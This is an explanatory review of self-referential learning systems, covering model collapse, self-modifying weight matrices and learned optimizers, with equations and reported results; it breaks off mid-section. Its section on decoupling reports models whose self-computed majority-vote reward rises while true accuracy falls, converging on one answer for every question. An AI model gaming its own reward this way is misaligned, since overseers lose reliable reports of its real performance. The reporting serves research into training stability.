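# When learning systems feed on themselves: the experimental record of degradation and stability

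## What is a self-referential learning system, and what counts as degrading?

A self-referential learning system is a machine learning system whose later learning depends on something it produced. This output may be changes to its own weights, the rule that updates the weights, training data, tasks and rewards, or program code. The loop is the cycle in which output becomes input, and a generation is one pass through it, such as one language model training on text from the previous model. Some loops improve a system for a long time, while others ruin it within a few generations. Much depends on the external signal, which is any information that enters the loop from outside, such as human data, the rules of a game, or the result of running a program.

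The term "self-referential" once had a narrower meaning. *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022) reserves it for a neural network that can change all of its own weights, whereas in an ordinary network a fixed algorithm changes them. A language model that trains on its own essays doesn't meet this definition, because a hand-written algorithm still updates it. But it shares the feature that matters for stability, which is that one generation can learn the mistakes of the previous one.

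Most of the literature is very recent. Of the 1,250 papers that Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, 74% date from 2026. The survey traces the ambition to build self-improving AI from I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" argument to present-day attempts to automate AI research.

### The machine learning involved

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the examples. Gradient descent does this by calculating which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, moving every weight slightly in that direction, and repeating.

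A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) after the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage, so a language model is a probability distribution over texts, and generating text means drawing from it. Its loss is low when it gave high probability to the tokens that came next. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) points out that "no term in its objective refers to the world", so high probability means that a text is typical, not that it is true. This matters in a loop because the text a model generates is typical of that model by construction, and the loss doesn't distinguish its false sentences from its true ones.

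Reinforcement learning does not use example texts. The model samples several answers to a question, each answer gets a reward, and the update makes the better-than-average answers more probable and the others less probable. The reward often comes from a verifier, a procedure such as a unit test or a proof checker that does not rely on the model's own assessment. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, note that when all sampled answers are right, or all are wrong, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from the question. This creates a loop even with a fixed list of questions and a perfect verifier, because the current model partly determines what the next one learns from.

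Researchers judge the result on held-out tests, which use problems kept out of training, because a network can memorise the problems it was trained on. Keeping the test problems separate is harder when a system learns in a loop. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) lists three things an apparent gain may depend on: the source of the feedback, the grader, and some use of the test data.

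### What goes back in

Start with weight changes. In Kirsch and Schmidhuber's network, each layer outputs an answer together with the ingredients of a change to its own weight matrix, and that change takes effect before the next input. They started from random weights and gave better-performing versions more running time. After about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection, the network always chose the paying lever of two. (Random tinkering with the weights did equally well on that task, though not on a harder one, balancing a pole.)

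The self-reference can also be one level up, in the update rule. A learned optimizer is a neural network that computes the weight updates for other networks, replacing gradient descent's fixed formula. In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (2021), a population of initially untrained optimizers trains itself. Progress starts slowly, then speeds up, because a better optimizer is also better at improving optimizers.

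In the simplest loop involving training data, a model generates text and its successor trains on it. In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) ran this loop for ten generations with GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI. Some loops also carry the model's weights forward from one generation to the next. *SIGMA* (2026) compares this setup with restarting every generation from the same base model, and reports that a geometric measure of the outputs' spread shrank much faster when the weights were carried forward.

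A system can also generate its tasks and rewards. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) give one language model two roles. As proposer it writes a short Python program with an input, and as solver it predicts what the program will print. A filter on generated items, called a data gate, admits only programs that run and print the same thing twice. The solver's reward can come from the Python interpreter or from agreement among the solver's own sixteen answers. Agreement is an intrinsic reward, meaning that it is computed only from the model's outputs. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) have the model generate only the reward. The mathematics problems come from outside, and the model's majority answer counts as correct.

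The last thing a system can feed back is code. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, and the program around the model (prompts, tools, memory) is text that the agent can edit. *SIA* (2026) describes an evolutionary version in which a population of agents proposes and tests changes to its own source code, and the best variants survive. *SIA* itself combines code edits with weight updates, so a single system can feed back both.

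*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) divides the field first by whether the model or the surrounding program changes, while Chen and colleagues divide it by what improves and how closely humans check it. For questions of stability, it seems more useful to classify systems by what they feed back into themselves, because that determines where an error occurs and what could remove it. For example, a filter can remove a false sentence, but a faulty update rule affects every later step.

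### Six outcomes

*Improvement* is a rise in true performance, normally accuracy on held-out problems, from generation to generation.

In a *plateau*, the loop keeps running but performance stops improving. Pu and colleagues saw this in their healthiest runs. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs still entered the training pool, and progress stopped once the solver had used up the old tasks. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) treats the plateau as the normal end state. In its equations, gains come from the gap between a model's ability to solve problems and its ability to check solutions, and performance approaches a limit exponentially.

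*Divergence* means that weights, updates or losses grow without bound, which usually ends in numerical failure. Learned optimizers are a standard example. *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization* (2022) reports that they diverge when they train a model for more steps than they were trained on. A plot of the loss is enough to detect divergence.

*Cycling*, in which a system learns something, loses it and learns it again, is harder to see because the overall score barely moves. Shen and colleagues detect it one problem at a time by adding up the sizes of every rise and fall in the probability of a correct answer. If that probability only rises, the sum cannot exceed 1, so a sum above 1 means that the probability both rose and fell.

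*Collapse* is a decline in accuracy or variety over generations, though researchers define "model collapse" in several competing ways. One measure of variety is entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many continuations and zero when it puts all of it on one. Another is the model's loss on rare cases in the data (the tails), computed separately from the rest.

*Decoupling* means that the system's own measure of success rises while its true performance does not. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found that majority-vote reward kept climbing as held-out accuracy fell. The gap between the two is the natural measure of decoupling. When Pu and colleagues removed the gate and rewarded agreement, the gap reached about 1.0, its maximum, within roughly 200 steps, because the answers agreed almost perfectly and were almost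 all wrong. Shafayat and colleagues found that such a model gives nearly the same final answer to every question, which is an optimal solution to the objective as written.

These outcomes overlap, and the last two often arrive together.

### How an average hides a failure

Suppose a model answers each of 100 problems correctly 30% of the time. Its pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is right, is 30%. Its pass@64, the share of problems for which at least one of 64 sampled answers is right, is practically 100%. Now suppose training leaves the model always right on 50 problems and always wrong on the other 50. Pass@1 has risen to 50%, while pass@64 has fallen to 50%. Whether this counts as progress depends on how the model will be used, but it is a problem for a training loop because reinforcement learning can only reinforce correct answers that the model still sometimes produces.

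A model's average score can rise even as it gets worse at some problems. Shen and colleagues split the net change in pass@1 into the gain from each problem's starting level to its best level so far, and the later loss from that best level. For an 8-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, ordinary reinforcement learning gained 28.2 points and lost 17.5, a net gain of 10.7. Picking the best of several noisy measurements can inflate both figures, but noise is unlikely to be the main cause, since mixing old correct answers back into training cut the loss to 4.5 and raised final accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, cites a starker result in which, across three models, 21.6% of problems were lost and 0.7% newly learned while pass@1 stayed flat or rose.

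Zhang's GPT-2 experiment shows the same thing over generations. It measures perplexity, a transformed average loss on real text, where lower is better. Between generations 0 and 2, perplexity improved from 30.9 to 23.0 while entropy fell from 3.48 to 2.64. By generation 10, perplexity was 208 and entropy was 0.78. The experiment would have looked like a success if it had stopped at generation 2. Zhang explains that common text dominates the average, so the rare cases, where the damage starts, hardly affect it.

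Zhang presents falling entropy as an early warning of degradation, but Zhang's own figures give some reason for caution about relying on entropy alone. Through generation 3, a parallel run with 10% real text had lower entropy than the run that later degraded, yet its perplexity never went above 34.

An average over different kinds of test can also mislead. Accuracy on the task the model was training for was 0.651 when Pu and colleagues let 20% of the failed programs through the gate, and 0.004 when they let 40% through. Yet at 40%, the average over a mixed set of tests was 0.329, slightly above the 0.313 from before training.

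### A one-line model of error

Much of this fits into one equation:

e(t+1) = a·e(t) + b

Here e(t) is the error in generation t, a is how strongly the loop passes error on, and b is the new error that each generation adds. Set b = 1 and start from no error:

| Generation | a = 0.8 | a = 1 | a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 | 5 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 10 | 26 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 20 | 187 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 50 | about 45,500 |

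When a is below 1, the error settles at b/(1 − a), which is 5 for a = 0.8. A system that starts with an error of 20 falls to the same level, so this column also describes improvement followed by a plateau. At a = 1, earlier error persists in full and the total grows by the same amount each generation. At a = 1.2, it grows by more each generation. The three loops still look fairly similar after five generations, which is a reason to distrust short experiments.

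All three cases have counterparts in research. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) derives a recurrence of this form for the random part of the error in a simple model. There, a is below 1 and b shrinks, so this part of the error vanishes. In *Context Collapse* (2026), each linear regression fits only the noisy outputs of the previous one. The parameters follow a random walk and the test error grows without limit, which is the a = 1 case. The explosive case resembles the "error avalanche" in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), where mistakes in a model's own solutions to n-digit problems harm its training for n+1 digits, until performance crashes.

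An external signal can work by lowering a. If outside data that carries none of the inherited error replaces a third of each generation's training data in the exploding loop, only two thirds of the old error gets through. This lowers a from 1.2 to 0.8, and the error settles at 5. If outside data makes up less than a sixth of the training data, a stays above 1 and the error still explodes, but more slowly.

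*Can Recommender Systems Teach Themselves?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of this kind for a system that recommends products and trains on generated customer histories. The generated data has weight λ and the original data has weight 1 − λ. The inherited error is multiplied by λ, so giving the original data more weight makes a smaller. Bad histories that pass the filter add a penalty that remains even when the inherited error is gone. That penalty is part of b in the one-line model, and the error can't fall below it.

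The model tracks a single error, so it cannot show rare cases disappearing while common ones improve, or a system's own score drifting away from the truth. The error cannot cycle when a is positive. The model also holds a and b fixed, although a majority vote can help early in training and do harm later, once the system being trained has changed.

It also doesn't guarantee that a particular outside check lowers a. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) reports on a code-writing model that trained on its own programs for five rounds. Without a filter, the model kept 36% of its initial score. With a filter that ran the programs, it kept only 25%, even though about 90% of the accepted code worked, up from 35%. Adding 5% of fresh verified code to the filtered data reduced the share of the initial score it kept to 18%.

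## What happens when a network rewrites its own weights?

When a network rewrites its own weights, each change often takes effect on the next input, which leaves no time to filter out bad changes. Stability therefore has to come from the form of the update or from evaluating its results afterwards.

### Addresses and an undo button

Jürgen Schmidhuber worked out the first design in 1992 and 1993. The network in Schmidhuber's *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (1993) is recurrent, meaning that its activations at one step feed into the next, and every connection in it has a binary address. One group of output units spells out an address, and the weight at that address then appears on a special input unit. Another group spells out the address of a weight to change, and one further output gives the amount, Δ:

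w(t+1) = w(t) + Δ(t) · g(‖adr(w) − mod(t)‖²)

Here adr(w) is the address of the weight w, mod(t) is the address that the outputs encode at time t, and g is close to 1 when the two match and close to 0 otherwise. Additional input units feed the network's errors back to it. Since the weights that produce the addresses have addresses too, the network can also change how it modifies its own weights.

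All of this is smooth enough for gradient descent to train the initial weights, but it requires a lot of computation. With n connections, each time step takes on the order of n² log n operations, or roughly ten million for a network of only 1,000 connections. Schmidhuber also warned of an unusually large number of local minima, which are poor solutions that no small change improves. The paper is a thought experiment with no training runs, so it shows that such a network is possible but not that it would stay stable.

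Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, took the more practical approach of undoing bad self-modifications. Their success-story algorithm periodically stops the learner and checks whether the average reward per step has been higher since each modification than since the one before it. Suppose a learner has averaged 0.5 points per step over 1,000 steps. It modified itself at steps 600 and 900, and has averaged 0.65 since the first modification and 0.60 since the second. The algorithm keeps the first modification and reverses the second.

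This test has the advantage of covering changes to the learning method as well as to behaviour, because it counts all the reward up to the present, not only the immediate effect. But it depends entirely on the reward, and a lucky stretch can keep a harmful modification in place until a later check. Kirsch and Schmidhuber point out that the learner also follows a single history of modifications, which slows exploration and may make poor use of parallel hardware.

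### A matrix that writes to itself

It took until 2022 for the weight matrix to get a thorough practical test. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, dropped the addresses and let the network change a whole pattern of weights at once. At each step, the matrix W turns the input x into an answer y, a key k, a query q and a learning rate β, and then updates itself:

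1. y, k, q, β = W(t−1) φ(x)
2. v̄ = W(t−1) φ(k)
3. v = W(t−1) φ(q)
4. W(t) = W(t−1) + σ(β) (v − v̄) ⊗ φ(k)

The function φ turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, and σ keeps the learning rate between 0 and 1. The outer product ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in another, so two lists of 100 numbers can change 10,000 weights.

The matrix works like a memory that returns a value for each key. Line 2 looks up the current value for k, and line 3 looks up the value for q, which becomes the target. Line 4 moves the value at k part of the way to the target, an update known as the delta rule. The location, content and strength of the write all come from the matrix being updated. Gradient descent trains only the initial matrix W(0).

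Irie and colleagues call φ crucial for stability. If we treat the target as fixed, an update multiplies the distance between the stored value and the target by 1 − σ(β)‖φ(k)‖². The components of φ(k) are positive and add up to 1, so its squared length is at most 1. The factor therefore lies between 0 and 1, and the stored value never overshoots the target. Without normalisation, a key might have a squared length of 5. At a learning rate of 0.5, the factor would then be −1.5, and the stored value would move past the target and end up 1.5 times as far away as it started.

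But the target doesn't stay fixed, because the same matrix produces it. With a normalised key of (0.6, 0.4), a normalised query of (1, 0) and a learning rate of 0.5, the update raises the value at the query by 0.30 of the gap between v and v̄, but the value at the key by only 0.26. The gap therefore grows by 4%, and fifty updates with the same key, query and learning rate would make it about seven times as large. A real network produces new keys and queries at every step, so this need not happen, but normalising the keys alone can't rule it out.

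### What the self-modification added

DeltaNet, the natural comparison, also uses the delta rule to update the weights of its memory as it runs. But a separate matrix produces the keys, values and learning rates for those updates, and that matrix's weights stay fixed.

| Test (Irie and colleagues) | Self-referential | DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, one example per class (%) | 97.4 | 97.2 |
| Mini-ImageNet, one example per class (%) | 47.0 | 47.0 |
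| Mini-ImageNet, five examples per class (%) | 61.4 | 62.7 |
| Mini-ImageNet after a task switch (%) | 53.3 | 50.4 |
| ProcGen games, unseen levels (score) | 20.0 | 18.6 |

The first three rows are few-shot tests, in which the network receives a few labelled images from each of five new classes and then classifies another image. Omniglot consists of handwritten characters and Mini-ImageNet of colour photographs. The two designs perform about equally well on these tests, although on the one-example Mini-ImageNet test the self-referential network had 3.6 million trainable weights and DeltaNet had 5.5 million.

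In the task-switch test, the network classifies a stream of images and receives each correct label one step late. After 74 steps, the stream changes without warning from Omniglot to Mini-ImageNet. Irie and colleagues interpret the 2.9-point lead as a sign of rapid adaptation. I would be cautious about that interpretation if "adaptation" means recovery from the switch.

The lead was still 2.8 points when the order was reversed and Mini-ImageNet came before the switch, so most of the advantage must come from something else.

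ProcGen generates endless levels for simple video games. Irie and colleagues trained one agent on six games at once and tested it on levels it had never seen. The full self-modifying network scored 20.0, while the same network without self-modification scored 15.3. Its 1.4-point lead over DeltaNet is much less certain, because the lead is smaller than the spread between runs and DeltaNet did slightly better on the training levels. The results are good evidence that changing weights at run time helps, but only weak evidence that changing the update rule helps too.

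In the same experiment, the weight changes accumulated over a whole game, and games grew longer as the agent improved, but gradient descent used only the last 50 steps. Irie and colleagues were unsure whether the process would stay stable for that long, so they also trained a version that cleared the accumulated changes every 50 steps. It scored 16.1 on unseen levels, about the same as an agent without self-modification, so the benefit came from letting the changes accumulate for longer.

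The initial training was less dependable. In many few-shot configurations, the network stayed at 20% accuracy, the level of guessing, for the entire run from some random starting points. The task-switch test worked only with large enough training batches. DeltaNet had similar trouble, so self-reference is probably not the cause. Irie and colleagues warn that the self-modifications are not guaranteed to preserve the objective the network was trained on.

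### Selection in place of outer training

Kirsch and Schmidhuber give a theoretical reason not to expect too much from self-reference. They compare a self-referential network with an ordinary recurrent one, whose weights stay fixed while its memory changes. A large enough recurrent network can store the self-referential network's weights in its memory, compute the same update and write the new weights back. A self-referential network can also imitate a recurrent one by leaving some of its weights unchanged. The two can therefore represent the same functions, and self-reference adds no representational power if gradient descent trains the initial values of both. One design may still be easier to train than the other.

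The argument changes when there is no outer training. A recurrent network then has fixed weights that nothing has set to useful values, whereas a self-referential network can in principle alter every value it starts with. This is the setting for Kirsch and Schmidhuber's fitness monotonic execution, the method that gives better-performing versions of a network more running time. It works as follows:

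1. Pick a stored version, favouring those with a higher average reward.
2. Run it for a fixed number of steps, during which it modifies itself.
3. Store the result as a new version and repeat.

To save memory, the method sorts recent versions into buckets by performance and samples the better buckets exponentially more often. Unlike the success-story algorithm, it doesn't have to undo a bad modification, because the earlier version is still stored and the bad one seldom runs again.

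The update rule also differs from the one in Irie and colleagues' network. It squeezes the two values into the range from −1 to 1 before subtracting them, so each update can change a weight by at most 2. Weights can still drift but can't grow exponentially.

On Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, self-modification made faster progress than random changes to the weights, and the best networks kept the pole up for about 100 steps. Kirsch and Schmidhuber take the faster progress as a sign that selection favours good ways of self-modifying as well as good behaviour. In another test, they used the two-lever task and switched at random intervals which lever gave the reward. Only networks that received the reward as an input adapted to the switches; self-modification could not make up for the missing signal in the others. These are tiny problems, and Kirsch and Schmidhuber call the evaluation "minimalistic".

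In *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues, 2025), each network in a population copies itself and makes random changes to the copy, and part of the network sets the size of those changes. The best performers become the next parents. In the paper's version of Cartpole, the controls reverse at generation 600 and return to normal at generation 1,000. All ten runs got back to the perfect score of 500 after both switches, usually within a few generations, but none of the five conventional evolutionary methods did so consistently.

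Some of the stability comes from hand-written limits. Pedersen and colleagues clip every weight to between −20 and 20 and limit the size of the changes. They also add a little random noise to every copy, so that a network that has reduced its own variation to zero can still increase it again. Clipping alone can't explain the recovery, because one of the methods that failed had the same limits on its weights. Keeping a population probably matters too. In a simpler navigation task, the best network before the switch left no successful descendants, and the best network after it came from a parallel family line.

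Copying can itself cause decay. Pedersen and colleagues describe Chang and Lipson's 2018 "neural network quine", a network that predicts its own weights and can also classify images. Its copies were imperfect, and after some generations they could no longer classify images. Randazzo and colleagues fixed this in 2021 by training networks so that a slightly damaged parent still produces a child close to the undamaged original, with some weights copied exactly. In the one-line error model, they brought the factor a below 1.

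### Nested Learning and Hope

The work so far used small networks, partly because self-modification is slow when each update has to finish before the next can begin. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, brought the idea to language models with more than a billion weights. They describe a model as a set of nested learning processes, each with its own data and speed. Ordinary training is the slowest process, and the changes a model makes while reading a text are among the fastest.

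Their language model, Hope, has two main parts. The first is a self-modifying module with separate memories for content, keys, values, learning rates and retention, where retention is the share of the old memory that survives an update. For each token, these memories produce the quantities that govern the next update. Each memory M also generates its own target, by applying itself to the current value v. The update is

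M(t) = M(t−1) (αI − η k kᵀ) − η ∇L

where α is the retention, η the step size, I the matrix that leaves everything unchanged, and ∇L the gradient of the squared difference between the memory's output for k and its target. The second part is a chain of ordinary network blocks that update at different speeds, so that slower blocks can keep what faster ones forget.

To make training fast enough, Hope processes text in chunks. It computes all the keys, values and step sizes for a chunk from the memories as they were at the start of that chunk, so the self-reference is slightly delayed. Behrouz and colleagues also normalise the keys and queries, and train the initial state of every memory in the outer loop, which they describe as essential for stable training.

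With 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens of training text, Hope reached a perplexity of 14.39 on Wikipedia text (lower is better). Titans, an earlier memory design, reached 15.60, and a standard transformer, the usual architecture for language models, reached 17.92. Average accuracy on a set of reasoning tests was 58.0% for Hope, 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for the transformer. Hope's self-modifying part contributed to these results. In a separate comparison, holding fixed the way the model produces values raised perplexity from 12.24 to 13.90, and doing the same for keys raised it to 13.77. The transformer was still better at recalling specific facts from a passage.

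Some of the evidence for Hope does not support self-reference. In the experiments on learning new classes and new languages one after another, Behrouz and colleagues adapted existing Llama models by letting some blocks update at different speeds, but kept standard attention instead of using the self-modifying module.

The designs differ more clearly on a set of small artificial tasks. One is to recognise strings with an even number of a's. DeltaNet and the transformer scored 0% on it, while Hope and the matrix from Irie and colleagues both scored 100%. An LSTM, a standard recurrent network with fixed weights, also scored 100%, so the task does not require self-reference, as one would expect from Kirsch and Schmidhuber's argument. Hope's practical advantage over the LSTM is that much of its training can run in parallel.

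### When does an update make the memory grow?

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionHOPE*, applied the same self-modifying rule to images and found that it was unstable without further limits. Their memories are plain matrices, which makes it possible to see why. The target is Mv and the current output is Mk, so the error is M(k − v). Writing δ for the discrepancy k − v, the whole update becomes a multiplication:

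M(t) = M(t−1) (αI − η k kᵀ − η δ kᵀ)

If the matrix in brackets stretches some direction, the memory grows in that direction, and the larger memory then produces the next key, value and step size. Peng and colleagues show that stretching is certain whenever

η ‖k‖ ‖k + δ‖ > 1 + α

For example, with a retention of 0.9, a key of length 1, a discrepancy of 2k and a step of 0.7, the left side is 0.7 × 1 × 3 = 2.1 and the right side is 1.9, so the memory must grow. Along k, the update multiplies the memory by 0.9 − 0.7 − 1.4 = −1.2, so its output for k flips sign and becomes 1.2 times as large. Ten such updates would make the output about six times as large, and fifty about 9,000 times.

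VisionHOPE prevents this with two limits on the step size. The injection limit, which is (1 − α)/‖δ‖ apart from a tiny constant that avoids division by zero, restricts how much the discrepancy can add. The spectral limit, 2α/‖k‖², stops the correction at the key from overshooting. In the example, the limits are 0.1/2 = 0.05 and 1.8, so the injection limit cuts the step from 0.7 to just under 0.05. The update now multiplies the memory by about 0.9 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.75 along k, and by 0.9 in directions perpendicular to k.

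The proof that this always works splits the matrix in brackets into αI − η k kᵀ and −η δ kᵀ. Under the spectral limit, the first part can't stretch anything by a factor of more than α. Under the injection limit, the second part contributes less than 1 − α, because the key's length is at most 1. Together they come to less than 1, so no update can increase the overall size of the memory. Peng and colleagues extend the proof to the chunked updates that VisionHOPE uses for speed.

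Any step up to about 0.63 would have been safe in this example, but the limit is stricter because it also has to cover less favourable cases. If the discrepancy were −2k, the factor along k would be 0.9 + η, and any step above 0.1 would make the memory grow.

Peng and colleagues then removed each limit in turn from a model with 22 million weights and trained it on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The full model classified 82.3% of test images correctly. Removing the injection limit made the computation diverge early in training, while removing the spectral limit left accuracy at 82.3%.

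The second result is less surprising because the spectral limit rarely has any effect. In the full model it changed only 0.0044% of updates. Retention starts at 0.9, which puts the limit at 1.8 or higher, while the steps start at about 0.017. The proof needs both limits, but in practice this model needed only the injection limit. Updates run into that limit far more often. In a variant that cut off any step above it, about half of all updates hit the limit, and accuracy was 81.8%. The full model instead compresses steps smoothly towards the limit, so a larger proposed step still produces a larger actual one.

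Stability required little sacrifice, but self-modification also improved accuracy only modestly. When Peng and colleagues held the rules for keys, values, step size and retention constant within each image, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 81.7%. They give one figure per variant, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be noise.

The guarantee is also narrower than "stable self-modification" might suggest. The model returns to its trained initial memories for each image, so errors can't build up from one image to the next, and it makes only 196 updates per scan at the standard resolution. A memory that can't grow can also still fade. Ten updates like the capped one in the example would leave about 6% of what it held along k. The proof also doesn't cover learned optimizers, where the loop runs through the loss of a second network.

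## Can a learned optimizer train itself?

A learned optimizer can train another learned optimizer. The population of initially untrained optimizers from 2021 improved itself this way, although ordinary machine learning tasks guided it throughout. A year later, an optimizer trained with much more compute failed to train a new optimizer of its own design. Learned optimizers are hard to train even by conventional means, which helps explain the failure.

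### A small network that picks the steps

Plain gradient descent multiplies each weight's gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to that weight) by a fixed learning rate. Adam, a standard hand-designed optimizer, also keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares to adjust each weight's step. A learned optimizer uses the same kind of information.

*Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2019) used a network with one hidden layer of 32 units as its learned optimizer. For each weight in the model being trained, the network takes the gradient, the weight's current value, running averages of past gradients, and the step number, and outputs a direction and a size that together give the update. Because the same network handles every weight separately, an optimizer with about 1,000 weights of its own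 can train a model of any size.

Training a learned optimizer takes two loops, as does training a learned reinforcement learning rule. In the inner loop, the optimizer trains a model for some number of steps, called the unroll. The outer loop then computes an outer loss, often the model's average loss over the unroll, and adjusts the optimizer's weights to lower it. A single outer update can therefore require hundreds or thousands of inner steps.

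### Why the outer loop is unstable

A mistake early in the unroll affects everything after it. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, write the model's distance from its ideal state at step m as

w(m) − w*(m) ≈ Σ C(n, m) ε(n)

where ε(n) is the optimizer's mistake at an earlier step n, and C(n, m) is how strongly that mistake carries forward to step m. This resembles the one-line error model, except that the factor a can change at every step. Early in outer training the optimizer makes many mistakes, so the later part of a long unroll often diverges.

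The outer gradient can grow even faster than the errors. Suppose the only thing to learn is the learning rate θ of plain gradient descent. Metz and colleagues show that the slope of the final loss with respect to θ is

dℓ(w(T))/dθ = −g(T) · Σ [(I − θH(T−1)) … (I − θH(i+1))] g(i)

Here g(i) is the model's gradient at step i and H(j) is the curvature of its loss at step j. The term for the first step contains a product of matrices from nearly every step of the unroll. If those matrices keep stretching some direction, the outer gradient grows exponentially with the number of steps.

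Long unrolls also make the outer loss very jagged. Metz and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional loss that has two valleys and an optimizer with adjustable momentum (how much of its previous movement it keeps). With low momentum the optimizer settles in the first valley, and with slightly more it rolls on to the second, so a tiny change in momentum at the boundary makes the final loss jump. Real networks are similarly sensitive. When Metz and colleagues trained a small network with Adam at learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, with all randomness held fixed, the runs started out alike but had separated widely by step 40.

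Researchers can shorten the unroll by cutting a run into segments and computing the outer gradient within each one, but this biases the gradient because it ignores how a step in one segment affects later segments. Metz and colleagues tested this by having the outer loop learn only Adam's learning rate for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The rate started at 0.001, close to the best value, and every run had 10,000 inner steps. With very short segments, the outer loop lowered the learning rate and made the outer loss worse. With segments of 1,000 or 10,000 steps, it raised the rate and improved the outer loss.

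The short-segment gradients, summed over a run, tended to point in the opposite direction from the true gradient. This is probably because smaller steps reduce the noise in the loss immediately, while the benefit of larger steps takes longer to appear.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies avoid differentiating through the unroll. They change the optimizer's weights slightly at random, run the inner loop, and see what happens to the loss. In the paired version, each random change ε gets one run with the change added and one with it subtracted:

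slope ≈ average of [L(θ + ε) − L(θ − ε)] · ε / (2σ²)

Now θ stands for all the optimizer's weights, L is the outer loss and σ is the typical size of the changes. Suppose one weight is 0.50 and σ is 0.01. If the outer loss is 2.0 with the weight at 0.51 and 1.6 with it at 0.49, the estimated slope is 0.4/0.02 = 20, so the outer loop should lower the weight. In practice, the method changes all the weights at once and averages the estimates from many pairs of opposite changes.

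This also smooths the outer loss. If the loss jumps by 0.4 over a distance of one millionth, its slope there is 400,000, but the test above still gives a slope of 20. Metz and colleagues found that at the start of outer training, estimates from ordinary differentiation through the unroll had about five orders of magnitude less variance than those from evolution strategies. By the end, the variance from differentiation was about twenty orders of magnitude greater, while that from evolution strategies had stayed constant. They combined the two estimates, giving more weight to whichever was less noisy at the time.

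The drawback is the number of runs needed. A later version, persistent evolution strategies, reduces the computation by updating the optimizer after short segments. It keeps a running total of the random changes since the start of the unroll, so a late loss is still attributed to the early changes that contributed to it. This removes the bias that short segments introduce but makes the estimates noisier.

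### Adding an ordinary gradient step

A better estimate of the outer gradient doesn't make a bad optimizer stable. *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization* looks at stability directly, for a quadratic loss whose lowest point moves randomly from one batch of data to the next. The optimizer combines an ordinary gradient step of size α with a learned part, which the paper represents by a matrix P:

φ(t+1) = φ(t) − (αI + P) ∇(t)

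Here φ(t) holds the weights of the model in training and ∇(t) is their gradient. If H is the curvature of the loss, each step multiplies the error, the weights' displacement from the minimum, by A = I − (αI + P)H, apart from the noise. The eigenvalues of A are the factors by which it stretches certain directions, so if one is larger than 1 in magnitude, errors in some direction grow exponentially.

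The theorem assumes that H is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, and that P is diagonalisable with real eigenvalues. No eigenvalue of A is then larger than 1 in size if

−α ≤ λmin(P) and λmax(P) ≤ 2/λmax(H) − α

where λmin and λmax are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. The first condition allows the learned part to push uphill, as long as the ordinary step pushes downhill at least as hard. The second condition prevents the combined step from overshooting the minimum by more than it started with.

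With one weight and a curvature of 1, the factor per step is simply 1 − α − P:

| Learned term P | Ordinary step α | Factor per step | Error after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | 1.1 | about 13,800 times as large |
| −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | about 0.00003 times as large |
| 1.9 | 0 | −0.9 | about 0.00003 times as large |
| 1.9 | 0.2 | −1.1 | about 13,800 times as large |

The first two rows show the remedy. The last two show its drawback, which is that adding an ordinary step makes an optimizer unstable if it already takes nearly the largest safe step. This matters in practice because neural network training tends to operate close to that limit.

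The ordinary step also keeps the outer gradient from becoming extremely large. Suppose the model starts at a distance of 1 from the minimum and the outer loss is the average of φ²/2 over the 100 steps. The slope of the outer loss with respect to P is then about −950 million in the first row of the table and about −0.25 in the second. In the paper's quadratic experiments, a well-chosen ordinary step led to near-optimal behaviour in under 1,000 outer updates, while poor choices took up to 100 times as many or never reached it.

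The theorem treats P as constant, but a neural optimizer's behaviour changes during training, so the theorem guarantees nothing for real networks. The same idea still helped with them. The paper's STAR optimizer adds an ordinary step, shrinks the optimizer's own weights during outer training, and rescales its output much as Adam does. After training on a single small task, STAR could train a transformer with 175 times as many weights for five times as many steps.

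### Training a successor

In the first of the two self-training experiments, one finished optimizer trained new ones. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, trained the original optimizer with Adam and evolution strategies on around 6,000 small machine learning tasks, using 1,024 parallel workers. The tasks included image classifiers, language models and simple mathematical functions. Unrolls started at 240 to 360 steps, and a second stage of training corrected the bias from these short unrolls.

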